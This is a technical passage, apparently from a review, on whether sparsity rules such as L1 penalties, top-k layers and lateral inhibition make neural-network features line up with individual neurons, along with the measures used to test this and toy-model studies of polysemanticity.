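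Suppose three units have the basis functions φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (1, 1)/√2 in a plane. The input (1, 1) equals both φ₁ + φ₂, with an L1 penalty of 2, and √2 φ₃, with a penalty of about 1.41, so the exact reconstruction with the lowest penalty uses only the third unit. For the input (1, 0), it uses only the first. The dot product φ₁·x is 1 for both inputs x, so the first unit's activity depends both on how closely its basis function matches the input and on which other units could account for that input.

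Choosing the basis functions of an overcomplete code involves more than choosing a rotation. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the basis functions. Rotating the coefficients by R and replacing Φ with ΦRᵀ gives the same reconstructions and leaves ΦΦᵀ unchanged. For the three functions above, ΦΦᵀ has 1.5 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Three functions spaced 120 degrees apart can also reconstruct every point in the plane, but their ΦΦᵀ has the same diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so no rotation of the coefficients can turn one set into the other. If an overcomplete dictionary has more meaningful units than an ordinary layer, some of the advantage may come from its larger number of directions.

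A network can find the coefficients through lateral inhibition. In 2008, Rozell and colleagues published a method for this called the locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, which changes according to

τ duᵢ/dt = φᵢ·x − uᵢ − Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)aⱼ,

where τ is a time constant, the sum runs over all the other units, and all basis functions have length 1. A unit's output aᵢ is its state after soft thresholding by λ. Olshausen, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, describes the inhibition as usually one-way, since only units above their threshold inhibit others.

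Once the states have settled, duᵢ/dt is zero, and rearranging gives

φᵢ·(x − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ) = uᵢ − aᵢ,

where the sum now includes unit i. Soft thresholding makes the right-hand side equal to λ for units with positive output and −λ for units with negative output, and keeps it between −λ and λ for silent units. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of

½‖x − Σⱼ aⱼφⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|,

so the resting state of the network solves the L1 problem.

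For the input (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the three units in the plane initially receive 1, 1 and 1.41. With thresholding but no inhibition, they would output 0.9, 0.9 and 1.31, and the reconstruction would be far too large. With inhibition, the third unit settles at 1.31 and reduces the states of the other two to about 0.07, below the threshold, so both output zero.

If the basis functions are perpendicular, φᵢ·φⱼ is zero for every pair, so there is no inhibition and each unit applies the soft threshold to its own input. In a winner-take-all layer, by contrast, a strong unit can silence another even if the two represent unrelated things. Lateral inhibition of the first kind finds the activations that an L1 penalty already favours for a given set of basis functions, so it is not a separate source of alignment. Learning those functions is a separate step.

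### How far the results carry over to trained networks

These experiments show that sparsity can tie features to units, at least when the data are sums of a few sparse parts. There is less reason to expect the same in a modern classifier or language model. All the networks in this section learned to cluster or reconstruct their inputs, or to represent them with little redundancy, so matching the parts of the data was nearly their whole objective. In a network trained on a task, a sparsity rule acts alongside a loss that may favour directions that combine the input variables, as in the layer that computed xy from x + y and x − y.

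These methods also compute activations differently from an ordinary layer. Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every image, and Földiák's network and the locally competitive algorithm both run until their units settle. In an ordinary layer, each activation comes from a single weighted sum and an activation function. A unit's activity therefore does not fall when another unit accounts for the input better, unless the weights or a rule such as top-k have that effect. In the example with three units in the plane, a single pass through the same weights and thresholds left all three active.

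Sparse coding of images is a closer precedent for sparse autoencoders, but the sparse coding units were the only hidden units in Olshausen and Field's model. A feature tied to a dictionary element was therefore also tied to one of the network's own neurons.

### Sparse units with random weights

The fruit fly's sense of smell shows that competition alone is not enough to give units meaning. Signals from about 50 types of receptor reach roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up about six inputs, chosen more or less at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%, leaving about 100 active cells to represent an odour.

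Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, recognised this as a form of locality-sensitive hashing. Such methods give each item a short code so that similar items tend to get the same or similar codes (UC San Diego news release). A program can then search for similar items by comparing only their codes. The fly's circuit does this because similar odours produce similar sums and so activate many of the same cells.

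Dasgupta and colleagues turned the circuit into an algorithm with random connections and winner-take-all selection. Their *Supplementary Materials for A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* describe tests on 10,000 items from each of four standard datasets, three derived from images and one from words. The algorithm found similar items more accurately than conventional locality-sensitive hashing, especially with short codes.

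The selection step privileges the unit axes, as in a top-k layer. But the connections never learn, so the data cannot move any unit's direction towards a feature. With 5% of cells active on each item, the average cell is active on 500 items out of 10,000, and those items need only share a high total on the cell's random set of inputs. One could call that total a feature, but a new random draw of connections would give different totals and a code that works about as well.

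Földiák's 2002 chapter points out that a code assigning each item a random set of active units can be exactly as sparse as one whose units represent meaningful properties, but it only identifies the item. With meaningful units, the overlap between two codes also shows in what respect the items are alike. The fly's code lies between the two, since its overlaps reflect how similar two odours are, but we can learn little from a single shared cell about why they are similar. A layer with random weights can be sparse and perform well, so these properties are weak evidence that a trained top-k layer has aligned features with its neurons.

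## How alignment between features and neurons is measured

A measure of alignment between features and neurons has to change when the axes rotate. Distances between activation vectors and the accuracy of a linear readout that can use every neuron stay the same under rotation, so they cannot measure alignment. Researchers therefore compute a score for each neuron, then repeat the computation after randomly rotating the activations. The difference between the original and rotated scores is the part due to the neuron axes.

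### Kurtosis across the neurons

Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure of the outliers in the residual stream that did not depend on an arbitrary threshold. They took the activation vector for one token, treated its n entries as a sample and computed the kurtosis

K(h) = [average of (hᵢ − m)⁴] / [average of (hᵢ − m)²]²,

where m is the mean of the entries and both averages run over the neurons. They then averaged K over many tokens.

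If features point in random directions, K should be about 3, the Gaussian value. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent Gaussian draws, and so do the coordinates of a weighted sum of such directions. In the trained model, K was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is K − 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Adam therefore caused the privileged basis, at least in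 this small model, as Elhage and colleagues had suspected.

High kurtosis can come from very few neurons. If 511 entries are standard Gaussian draws and one entry is 20, K is about 100, even though the other 511 axes are no different from random directions. Kurtosis can also be low when features align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that K would be 3 even with every feature on an axis if the features' own activations were Gaussian.

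### Matching neurons between networks

If the neuron axes matter, networks trained separately might arrive at similar neurons. To test this, one records how the neurons of two networks respond to the same inputs, then shifts and scales each neuron's list of responses to have mean zero and length 1. The dot product xᵢ·yⱼ is then the correlation between neuron i of one network and neuron j of the other. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, define the similarity of the two networks as

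s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ,

where P is a table of non-negative matching weights. With Nₓ neurons in one network and N_y in the other, each row of P must sum to 1/Nₓ and each column to 1/N_y. For networks of equal size, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. If the sizes differ, a neuron can divide its weight among several partners.

Semi-matching, a simpler rule, pairs each neuron with its best partner, even if several neurons end up with the same partner. This inflates the similarity scores of wide layers. Khosla and Williams give the example of two networks that have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a larger network that contains all six neurons. Semi-matching gives the large network a perfect similarity of 1 with each small one, while soft matching gives 0.5.

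To test whether the similarity between two networks depends on their neuron axes, Khosla and Williams drew a random rotation Q and applied a fraction α of it, written Q^α, to one of the networks, increasing α from 0 to 1. In image classifiers, the similarity fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers. It also fell with rotation when the two networks had different architectures or training datasets.

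Matching requires no labels, so it cannot show what the shared neurons represent. A matching score is also hard to interpret on its own. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) compared pairs of image classifiers in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They found that two networks with random weights matched better than two trained ones, except among the narrowest networks. Making the networks up to 32 times as wide hardly changed the match between trained ones.

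But in another experiment, Brown and colleagues found that the axes mattered a great deal. They took a classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the values entering a layer's ReLUs, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. When they did this to successive layers, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained. Many different sets of neurons may therefore work equally well, even though a random rotation of any one set works badly.

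In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to influence the axes directly by training 180 image classifiers with an extra loss term that either raised or lowered soft matching with a reference network. The classifiers that matched the reference were more accurate, whichever layer the term applied to, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. But soft matching also depends on the overall shape of the representation, so lowering it may have harmed the representation in ways unrelated to the choice of axes.

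### A baseline from ordinary language models

The comparison of 12 language models by de Varda and colleagues provides a baseline for networks trained without an explicit sparsity rule. They used semi-matching, pairing each neuron of one model with the neuron of the other that had the highest absolute correlation with it on some of the sentences. They then measured each pair's correlation on other sentences, because choosing the best of many candidates inflates its correlation on the data used to choose it. With 768 unrelated neurons and 376 sentences, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.17 by chance.

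A random rotation lowers the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25. The unrounded drop is 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. The correlation remains high after rotation because the models represent similar information, and among hundreds of directions, one usually resembles a given neuron. Semi-matching favours wide models, but this bias should largely cancel in the difference because a rotation does not change a model's width.

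De Varda and colleagues also matched neurons to 23 linguistic variables, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly a word evokes sight or touch. The advantage of the original axes ranged from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for the sensory ratings. They then searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it outperformed the original axes on every comparison in all 12 models, so they call the axes only "partially canonical". A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic variables together reached average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. This is a generous upper bound, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room to place 23 directions on or near separate axes.

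The effect grew during training. In five sizes of the Pythia language model, the average difference between original and rotated axes was 0.003 with random initial weights (not distinguishable from zero) and 0.014 after 143,000 training steps. Most of the increase came after step 30,000.

These figures describe the residual stream, which has no elementwise activation function. They are a suitable baseline for a sparsity rule applied to it, but a rule applied in the MLP layers needs to be compared with ordinary MLP neurons.

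### Counting concept detectors

Image networks allow a more direct test, because people can label what each part of an image shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit j, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Let Mⱼ be the area where the unit is above its threshold and L_c the area labelled with concept c. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area,

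IoU(j, c) = |Mⱼ ∩ L_c| / |Mⱼ ∪ L_c|,

with both areas added up over the images. A unit counts as a detector for c if this exceeds 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

Bau and colleagues applied the test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. A random rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the drop did not reflect a loss of accuracy.

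The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers 1% of the image area, a unit qualifies as a detector when only about 12% of its selected area falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues also kept only the best label for each unit, even if the unit passed the threshold for several. A detector is therefore not necessarily monosemantic.

The test can also miss real detectors. A unit selects only about 0.5% of the area, so even a perfect unit would score below 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of it. The test also cannot credit a unit for detecting a concept that has no label. Very sparse layers pose another problem, because a unit active at fewer than 0.5% of positions has no positive threshold that selects the required share.

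### Correlation with known features

When the true features are known, as in artificial data, one can compare them with the neurons directly. The mean correlation coefficient for d features z₁, …, z_d is

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, h_π(i))|,

where each feature is paired with a different neuron. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use for this purpose to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. Zhou and Klindt measured alignment in their classifiers in the same way.

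The coefficient can be high by chance in small layers. With two neurons and two independent features of equal variance, it is 1 when the features align with the neurons and 0.71 when they are at 45 degrees to them. Its average over all rotations is 0.90, so a score of 0.9 in such a layer is not evidence of alignment.

Correlated features also inflate the correlation coefficient between a neuron and its main feature, as *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows. Suppose two neurons compute h₁ = a + b/2 and h₂ = b + a/2, where the features a and b have equal variance. The coefficient between h₁ and a is 0.89 if a and b are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8, although the neurons mix the features in the same way in both cases.

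*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports, alongside the mean correlation, the share of the features' variance that a linear function of all the activations can predict. Rotating the activations does not change this share. If it is high and the mean correlation is low, the network has encoded the features but has not aligned them with individual neurons, as in Zhou and Klindt's failed runs.

### A rotating spotlight

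Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, measures whether whole activation vectors gather around the axes. The method takes two axes eᵢ and eⱼ, turns a unit vector b(θ) = cos θ eᵢ + sin θ eⱼ through a full circle, and records

f(θ) = share of activation vectors h for which (h/‖h‖)·b(θ) ≥ ε.

With ε = 0.9, f is the share of vectors within about 26 degrees of b(θ). If activations cluster on the axes, f peaks whenever b(θ) points along an axis.

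Bird used the method to test whether activation functions cause the clustering. He trained autoencoders on small images, using activation functions that acted along chosen directions other than the neuron axes. He avoided the Adam optimizer, and he left out the activation function just before the measured layer so that it could not produce the clusters by itself. The activations clustered around the chosen directions after training but not before, and they did not cluster around the neuron axes.

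The method can miss aligned features that are active together. If m neurons are equally active, the activation vector has a cosine of 1/√m with each of their axes. Even for two neurons this is 0.71, below the cut-off of 0.9. A top-k layer with k = 50 and one perfect feature per neuron might therefore show no peaks.

Clusters on the neuron axes do not necessarily correspond to meaningful features. Bird looked at how some neurons responded to different classes of image. One neuron's response was negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which he interpreted as distinguishing woodland scenes from sky and water. But he had picked these examples by hand, and he called the results preliminary.

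### How a random top-k layer scores

Top-k rules and L1 penalties make neurons fire rarely, and some measures improve whenever neurons fire rarely, even if the neurons have learned nothing. *TopK Language Models* uses one such measure, token entropy. A neuron's token entropy is −Σ p_t log₂ p_t, where p_t is the share of its activations that occur on token t. Low entropy means that few kinds of token activate the neuron, which seems a reasonable sign that it has a specific meaning.

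The table compares an ordinary ReLU with a rule that keeps the 50 largest activations. Both use the same untrained layer of 1,000 neurons with random weights. The inputs are 1,000 equally common tokens, each represented by a fixed random vector.

| Measure | ReLU | Top 5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that activate a typical neuron | 50% | 5% |
| Token entropy of a typical neuron | 9.0 bits | 5.6 bits |
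| Kurtosis across neurons | about 5 | about 21 |
| Kurtosis after a random rotation | about 3 | about 3 |

The top-k layer scores as far more specialised on these measures, even though each of its neurons, like the fly's Kenyon cells, responds to inputs that share only a high value along a random direction. Lowering the biases until 5% of the ReLU neurons fire, one way a network can reduce an L1 penalty, would have much the same effect. With k = 1, every activation vector would lie exactly on an axis, and the spotlight method would show perfect clustering.

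A rotated baseline does not solve this problem. The gap between 21 and 3 shows that the top-k rule treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, but that difference follows from the rule itself. Correlation with known features is less likely to mislead. If the inputs were mixtures of 1,000 independent features, the best match for a feature among these random neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.1, and the top-k rule would lower it further.

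The same thing happens with real data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with an untrained top-k autoencoder and with random activations. Two monosemanticity scores hardly differed between the trained autoencoders and these baselines, but scores that matched hidden units to labelled concepts were clearly lower for the baselines.

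Asking a language model to explain units has the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained transformers and to transformers with random weights. Explanations of the autoencoders' hidden units got surprisingly similar scores in both cases. The random transformers had learned nothing for the units to reflect, though the units may have picked up regularities in the text because the autoencoders were themselves trained.

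### What a fair test would need

A test of whether a sparsity rule aligns features with neurons should compare pairs of networks that have the same data, architecture, optimizer and initial weights and differ only in the rule. Caples and Neuhaus used this approach to test the optimizer, varying it alone. Several pairs are needed because results vary between runs.

The networks should also perform the task equally well. Otherwise, the sparse network's neurons might be simpler because it has learned less. The networks should have equal width too, since Bau and colleagues detected more concepts when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. Matching both performance and width can be hard because a sparsity rule often raises the loss at a given width.

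*Sparse Transformer* therefore uses two dense baselines, one with the same loss and one with the same width. A language model described each of 100 random neurons from examples that activated it strongly, then used the description to distinguish examples that activated the neuron from examples that did not. Its accuracy was 87% for the top-k model, 61% for the dense model with equal loss and 67% for the dense model with equal width (chance is 50%). Neither better performance nor greater width explains the gain. Running the same test on a top-k model with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from rare firing alone.

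Testing whether the rule causes alignment requires measurements at several settings. If it does, alignment should change as λ rises from zero or as k falls from the full width of the layer. These measurements also show whether alignment keeps improving or peaks before task performance drops.

Each network needs a baseline in which its activations are rotated after training. For a linear layer, a stronger test is to train a network with the sparsity rule applied in rotated coordinates, replacing h with Rᵀ TopK(Rh) for a fixed random rotation R. If the rule causes the alignment, features should align with the rows of R. If they still align with the neurons, something else, such as Adam, is probably responsible. This test adapts Bird's experiment by rotating a sparsity rule instead of the activation function.

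Researchers should know the features from the start, or have them labelled by people who have not seen the neurons. Choosing labels after looking at a neuron's strongest activations makes it too easy to find a pattern. Researchers should also use one set of inputs to match neurons to features and another to score the matches, as de Varda and colleagues did. With artificial features, they can also vary one feature at a time and measure how much each neuron responds to features other than its match, for example with the monosemanticity ratio that Jermyn and colleagues used in toy models.

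A neuron's correlation with a feature does not show that the network uses the neuron for that feature. To test this, one can set the neuron's activation to zero and measure how much the loss rises on inputs with each feature. If the neuron represents one feature, the loss should rise mainly on inputs with that feature, and the increase should be more concentrated there than after removing a random direction from the same activations. The comparison should use inputs on which the neuron is active, because removing a neuron that rarely fires changes the average loss little, whatever the neuron represents.

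In a top-k layer, the neuron being tested has to be removed after the top k neurons are selected. Otherwise the next-strongest neuron takes its place, and the test measures the effect of both changes. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other neurons may carry the same feature. Bird found several neurons in one network that responded to nearly the same scenes, and removing any one of them might have changed little.

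## Small models whose true features are known

Researchers choose the features in a toy model, so they can check every neuron against the complete list. Two teams have used toy models to study an L1 penalty on activations. One used a ReLU layer, whose neurons already form a privileged basis. The other used a linear layer, where only the penalty distinguishes the neuron axes from rotated ones.

### Recovering 512 features from 64 numbers

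Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated data from 512 features. Each feature was on with probability 1/64 and then had a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about eight were on at a time. A fixed random matrix P compressed the feature vector f into 64 numbers, x = Pf, and the network had to recover f from x. It computed

h = ReLU(L₁x + b) and y = L₂h,

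where L₁ and L₂ are weight matrices, and training minimised ‖f − y‖². The hidden layer usually had 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

The layer therefore had enough neurons for one per feature, but the features overlapped in the input. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/8, so the network had to distinguish each feature from the interference caused by the others.

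To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength. If hᵢ(Fⱼ) is neuron i's activation when only feature j is on, its monosemanticity ratio is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / [δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ))],

where δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero if the neuron never responds. The ratio is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single feature and 0.25 for one that responds equally to four. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its ratio was above 0.999. This is strict, since a neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.002 for another fails. They called the exact cut-off arbitrary, but many neurons had a ratio of almost exactly 1.

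They first trained the network at different learning rates without a sparsity penalty. Every run reached the same loss, but the neurons differed greatly between runs. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, so 513 of the 1,024 neurons were monosemantic. The other four features had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999.

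The loss therefore did not indicate whether the neurons were monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suspected that the runs had ended in separate minima, because they would have expected the number of monosemantic neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off if a path of equal loss connected the minima. Zhou and Klindt had a similar problem with classifiers that recovered the features in the wrong coordinates. Besides adding weight decay, they tried replacing the ReLU with an exponential function followed by rescaling, which improved gradient flow.

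### Negative biases and the L1 penalty

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias can block interference from other features. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights lie along one feature's direction, so that it receives 1 when that feature is fully on. Each of the other 511 features typically contributes about 1/8 or −1/8 on its own, and the largest contribution is usually about 0.4. A bias of −0.4 therefore keeps the neuron silent for nearly all of them. In the trained network, the monosemantic neurons began to respond when their feature's strength reached about 0.4.

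However, the ratio tests only one feature at a time, and interference from several features can add up. In the same example, the neuron's own feature occurs on 1.6% of inputs. On roughly 2% of the inputs without it, other features together would push the neuron above its threshold. Most of these activations would be weak, but a neuron with a perfect ratio could still be active more often without its feature than with it.

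Jermyn and colleagues then lowered every starting bias by 1, which left all the neurons inactive and without a gradient. Weight decay applied only to the biases slowly brought the biases back towards zero until neurons began to activate. They switched this decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would minimise the task loss alone. With these changes, training produced highly monosemantic solutions even at low learning rates, at about the same loss as before.

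For comparison, they trained networks with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations and starting biases that averaged zero. Too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and too strong a penalty hurt task performance. The network with negative starting biases had about as many monosemantic neurons as the best L1 network, with similar or slightly lower loss.

An L1 penalty changes the loss to favour sparser minima, while the starting bias only affects which minimum of the original loss training finds. A comparison between networks with and without L1 can therefore depend heavily on the starting biases and learning rate. With favourable starting biases, the network without L1 may have just as many monosemantic neurons.

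Even the most monosemantic networks with 64 inputs kept a group of about 65 neurons that responded to many features. The group's size depended on the number of inputs, with 33 neurons for 32 inputs and 130 for 128. Together these neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to its feature's strength. This helped because a weak signal might be a real feature, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. A linear function of 64 inputs has rank at most 64, so more of these neurons would add little. Jermyn and colleagues did not know why there was usually one more neuron than inputs.

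When a feature had two monosemantic neurons, the second added a bend to the curve relating the feature's strength to the output, so it was not just a spare copy. One ReLU neuron allows only one bend. With two, the output could stay flat for weak signals, rise steeply where the signal was ambiguous, and then closely follow strong signals.

The bias method worked less well outside these conditions. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks with negative starting biases had slightly higher losses than the more polysemantic ones, but with more than 512 they had lower losses. Monosemantic neurons almost disappeared once about 128 features were on at a time, twice the number of inputs. When networks computed the absolute values of signed features, the more monosemantic ones had lower losses, but producing them reliably required a negative starting bias and either slow bias decay or a high learning rate.

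### Three forces in a linear layer

In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, polysemantic neurons improved performance on the task or at least did not harm it. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe another origin, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and training strengthens the overlap even though other neurons are free. They found that either regularisation or noise in the neurons can cause this.

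*Incidental polysemanticity* studies an L1 penalty in an autoencoder with n features and m hidden neurons, where m is at least as large as n. Each input has exactly one feature on, with strength 1. The hidden layer is linear and has no biases, so feature i produces the activation vector Wᵢ, which is its list of m weights. The decoder reuses these weights and applies a ReLU, so its output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ).

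The reconstruction is perfect if every Wᵢ has length 1 and no two of them have a positive dot product. The full loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁].

The first two terms depend only on lengths and dot products, so only the L1 term favours the neuron axes.

Gradient descent moves Wᵢ in the direction

4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − 4 Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ).

The report treats the three terms as forces.

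- Feature benefit lengthens Wᵢ until its length is 1.
- Interference pushes Wᵢ away from vectors that point in similar directions. Its factor is 4 rather than 2 because each pair appears twice in the loss.
- Regularisation pushes every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength.

We can drop the factors of 4 by changing the unit of time and the value of λ. Interference is weak at first, because the random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Ignoring it, a weight of size w in Wᵢ changes at the rate

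(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)(w − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

While the vector is shorter than 1, weights larger than θ grow and smaller ones shrink, because the feature benefit is proportional to a weight's size and the L1 force is not.

The threshold θ also moves. The length of Wᵢ changes slowly, so feature benefit and regularisation nearly balance along it, which gives (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁. Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

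θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖² / ‖Wᵢ‖₁.

The threshold θ is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. For the weights (0.72, 0.56, 0.40), θ is about 0.59, so the first weight grows and the other two shrink. The gaps between weights all grow by the same factor, so the weights are about (0.89, 0.45, 0) when the third reaches zero. By then θ has risen to about 0.74, so the second weight keeps shrinking until only the first remains.

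In this approximation λ cancels from the threshold, so it affects the speed of the process more than the outcome. A single weight remains after a time of order 1/λ. The report calls this a winner-take-all dynamic, but the weights of one feature compete over the course of training and the winner keeps the feature permanently, whereas neurons in a top-k layer compete again on every input.

### Two features on one neuron

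Interference becomes important when two features have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the dot product is positive and interference pushes both weights toward zero. For weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the push on the larger is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20 and the push on the smaller is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. It usually falls to zero, and its feature has to be represented by another neuron.

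If the weights have opposite signs, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the features don't interfere and both can stay on the neuron. One ends up with a weight of 1 and the other with −1, like the neuron in the first section that stored a − b, and the output ReLUs can separate them. The L1 penalty is λ for each feature, as it would be with separate neurons. Sharing therefore doesn't change the loss, and training does not tend to undo it.

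To estimate how often this happens, suppose each feature ends up on the neuron where its starting weight is largest. Two features choose the same neuron with probability 1/m and have opposite signs there half the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m.

With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features. About 32 of these pairs share a neuron, and about 16 of those have opposite signs. The network therefore has about 16 polysemantic neurons, even though it has four neurons for every feature.

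| Neurons (m), for 256 features | Expected shared neurons | Share of features without a neuron of their own |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.8% |

The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the total number of neurons, and the predicted constant of ¼ was fairly accurate.

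The estimate should still roughly hold at m = n, where many features lose their first choice of neuron. Each neuron has two places, one for a positive and one for a negative weight. If the displaced features end up in free places at random, the n features occupy n of the 2m places. The expected number of neurons with both places filled is then n(n − 1)/(4m − 2), almost the same as before.

To remove polysemanticity here, the number of neurons has to approach the square of the number of features. One neuron per feature would be enough if a shortage of neurons were the only cause. The team also suggested duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and continuing training. They hoped each copy would take over one feature, but had not tested this.

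### What if features occur together?

One reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. When two features share a neuron and both are on, their activations cancel, and both outputs are zero. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if each feature were on independently with a high enough probability. The team agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not varied how often features occurred together.

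Separate neurons become the better solution when the two features occur together. On an input with both features on, a shared neuron gives a squared error of 2 and no L1 penalty, while separate neurons give no error and a penalty of 2λ. Separate neurons therefore have the lower loss whenever λ is below 1.

Training may still not find that solution. Suppose one feature of a settled pair acquires a small weight a on an unused neuron. The L1 penalty rises in proportion to a, but the reconstruction error falls only in proportion to a², so the penalty removes the new weight. Joint occurrences would have to separate the features earlier, while their weights are still spread over many neurons. This is plausible for features that often occur together, but rare joint occurrences may not be enough.

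The same reader asked why the model needed an L1 penalty, since without one, features would not be penalized for sharing neurons and one might expect even more polysemantic neurons. The team replied that without L1 every neuron would have non-zero weights for every feature, but this would mean little because the hidden space could be rotated freely. The reader accepted this.

### Later work on the mechanism

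In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that starting weights and regularisation can produce polysemantic neurons even when every feature could have its own dimension. They conclude that the cause of polysemantic responses cannot be identified from the responses alone. They define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a given type of decoder can still recover each one. Two features in opposite directions on one neuron meet both conditions with a ReLU decoder, so even superposition by this definition does not prove that a layer has too few neurons.

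*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites sparse regularisation and noise as incidental causes, but bases its own theory on superposition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* avoids accidental sharing by assuming a very wide layer, with at least n² hidden units for n features in its proof for sparse autoencoders. At that width, each feature very probably has a unit that starts out strongly aligned with it and much less aligned with any other feature. The estimate for the linear autoencoder gives a width of the same order, since it predicts less than one shared neuron at m = n².

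Polysemanticity can also arise when features often occur together, at least in sparse autoencoders. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this effect depends on how often two features are on together rather than on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each on 90% of the time are uncorrelated but occur together on 81% of inputs, so one unit can represent their combination. As two features occur together more often, they might therefore first become less likely to share a neuron with opposite signs, then more likely to share one with the same sign.

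Neurons can specialise without a sparsity penalty. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters. The target depended on a different input coordinate in each cluster. They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed within about 26 degrees of the plane spanned by one cluster's mean and that cluster's predictive coordinate.

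With ReLUs, 16% of the active neurons were specialised, compared with almost none after they randomised the weight directions. About two-thirds of the specialised neurons, or a tenth of all active neurons, had more than half of their squared activation on their own cluster when all clusters were weighted equally. With ReGLU, an activation function that multiplies a ReLU by a second weighted sum of the inputs, 44% of active neurons were specialised, and 96% of those responded mainly to their own cluster. The choice of activation function can therefore matter a good deal even without a sparsity rule.

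### Strengthening a basis and creating one

In the ReLU networks of Jermyn and colleagues, L1 strengthened an existing basis, and a well-chosen initial bias had about as large an effect. In the linear autoencoder, L1 created the basis and aligned features with neurons almost completely, with every final weight either zero or close to 1 or −1. But when the autoencoder had as many neurons as features, about a quarter of the neurons still represented two features each.

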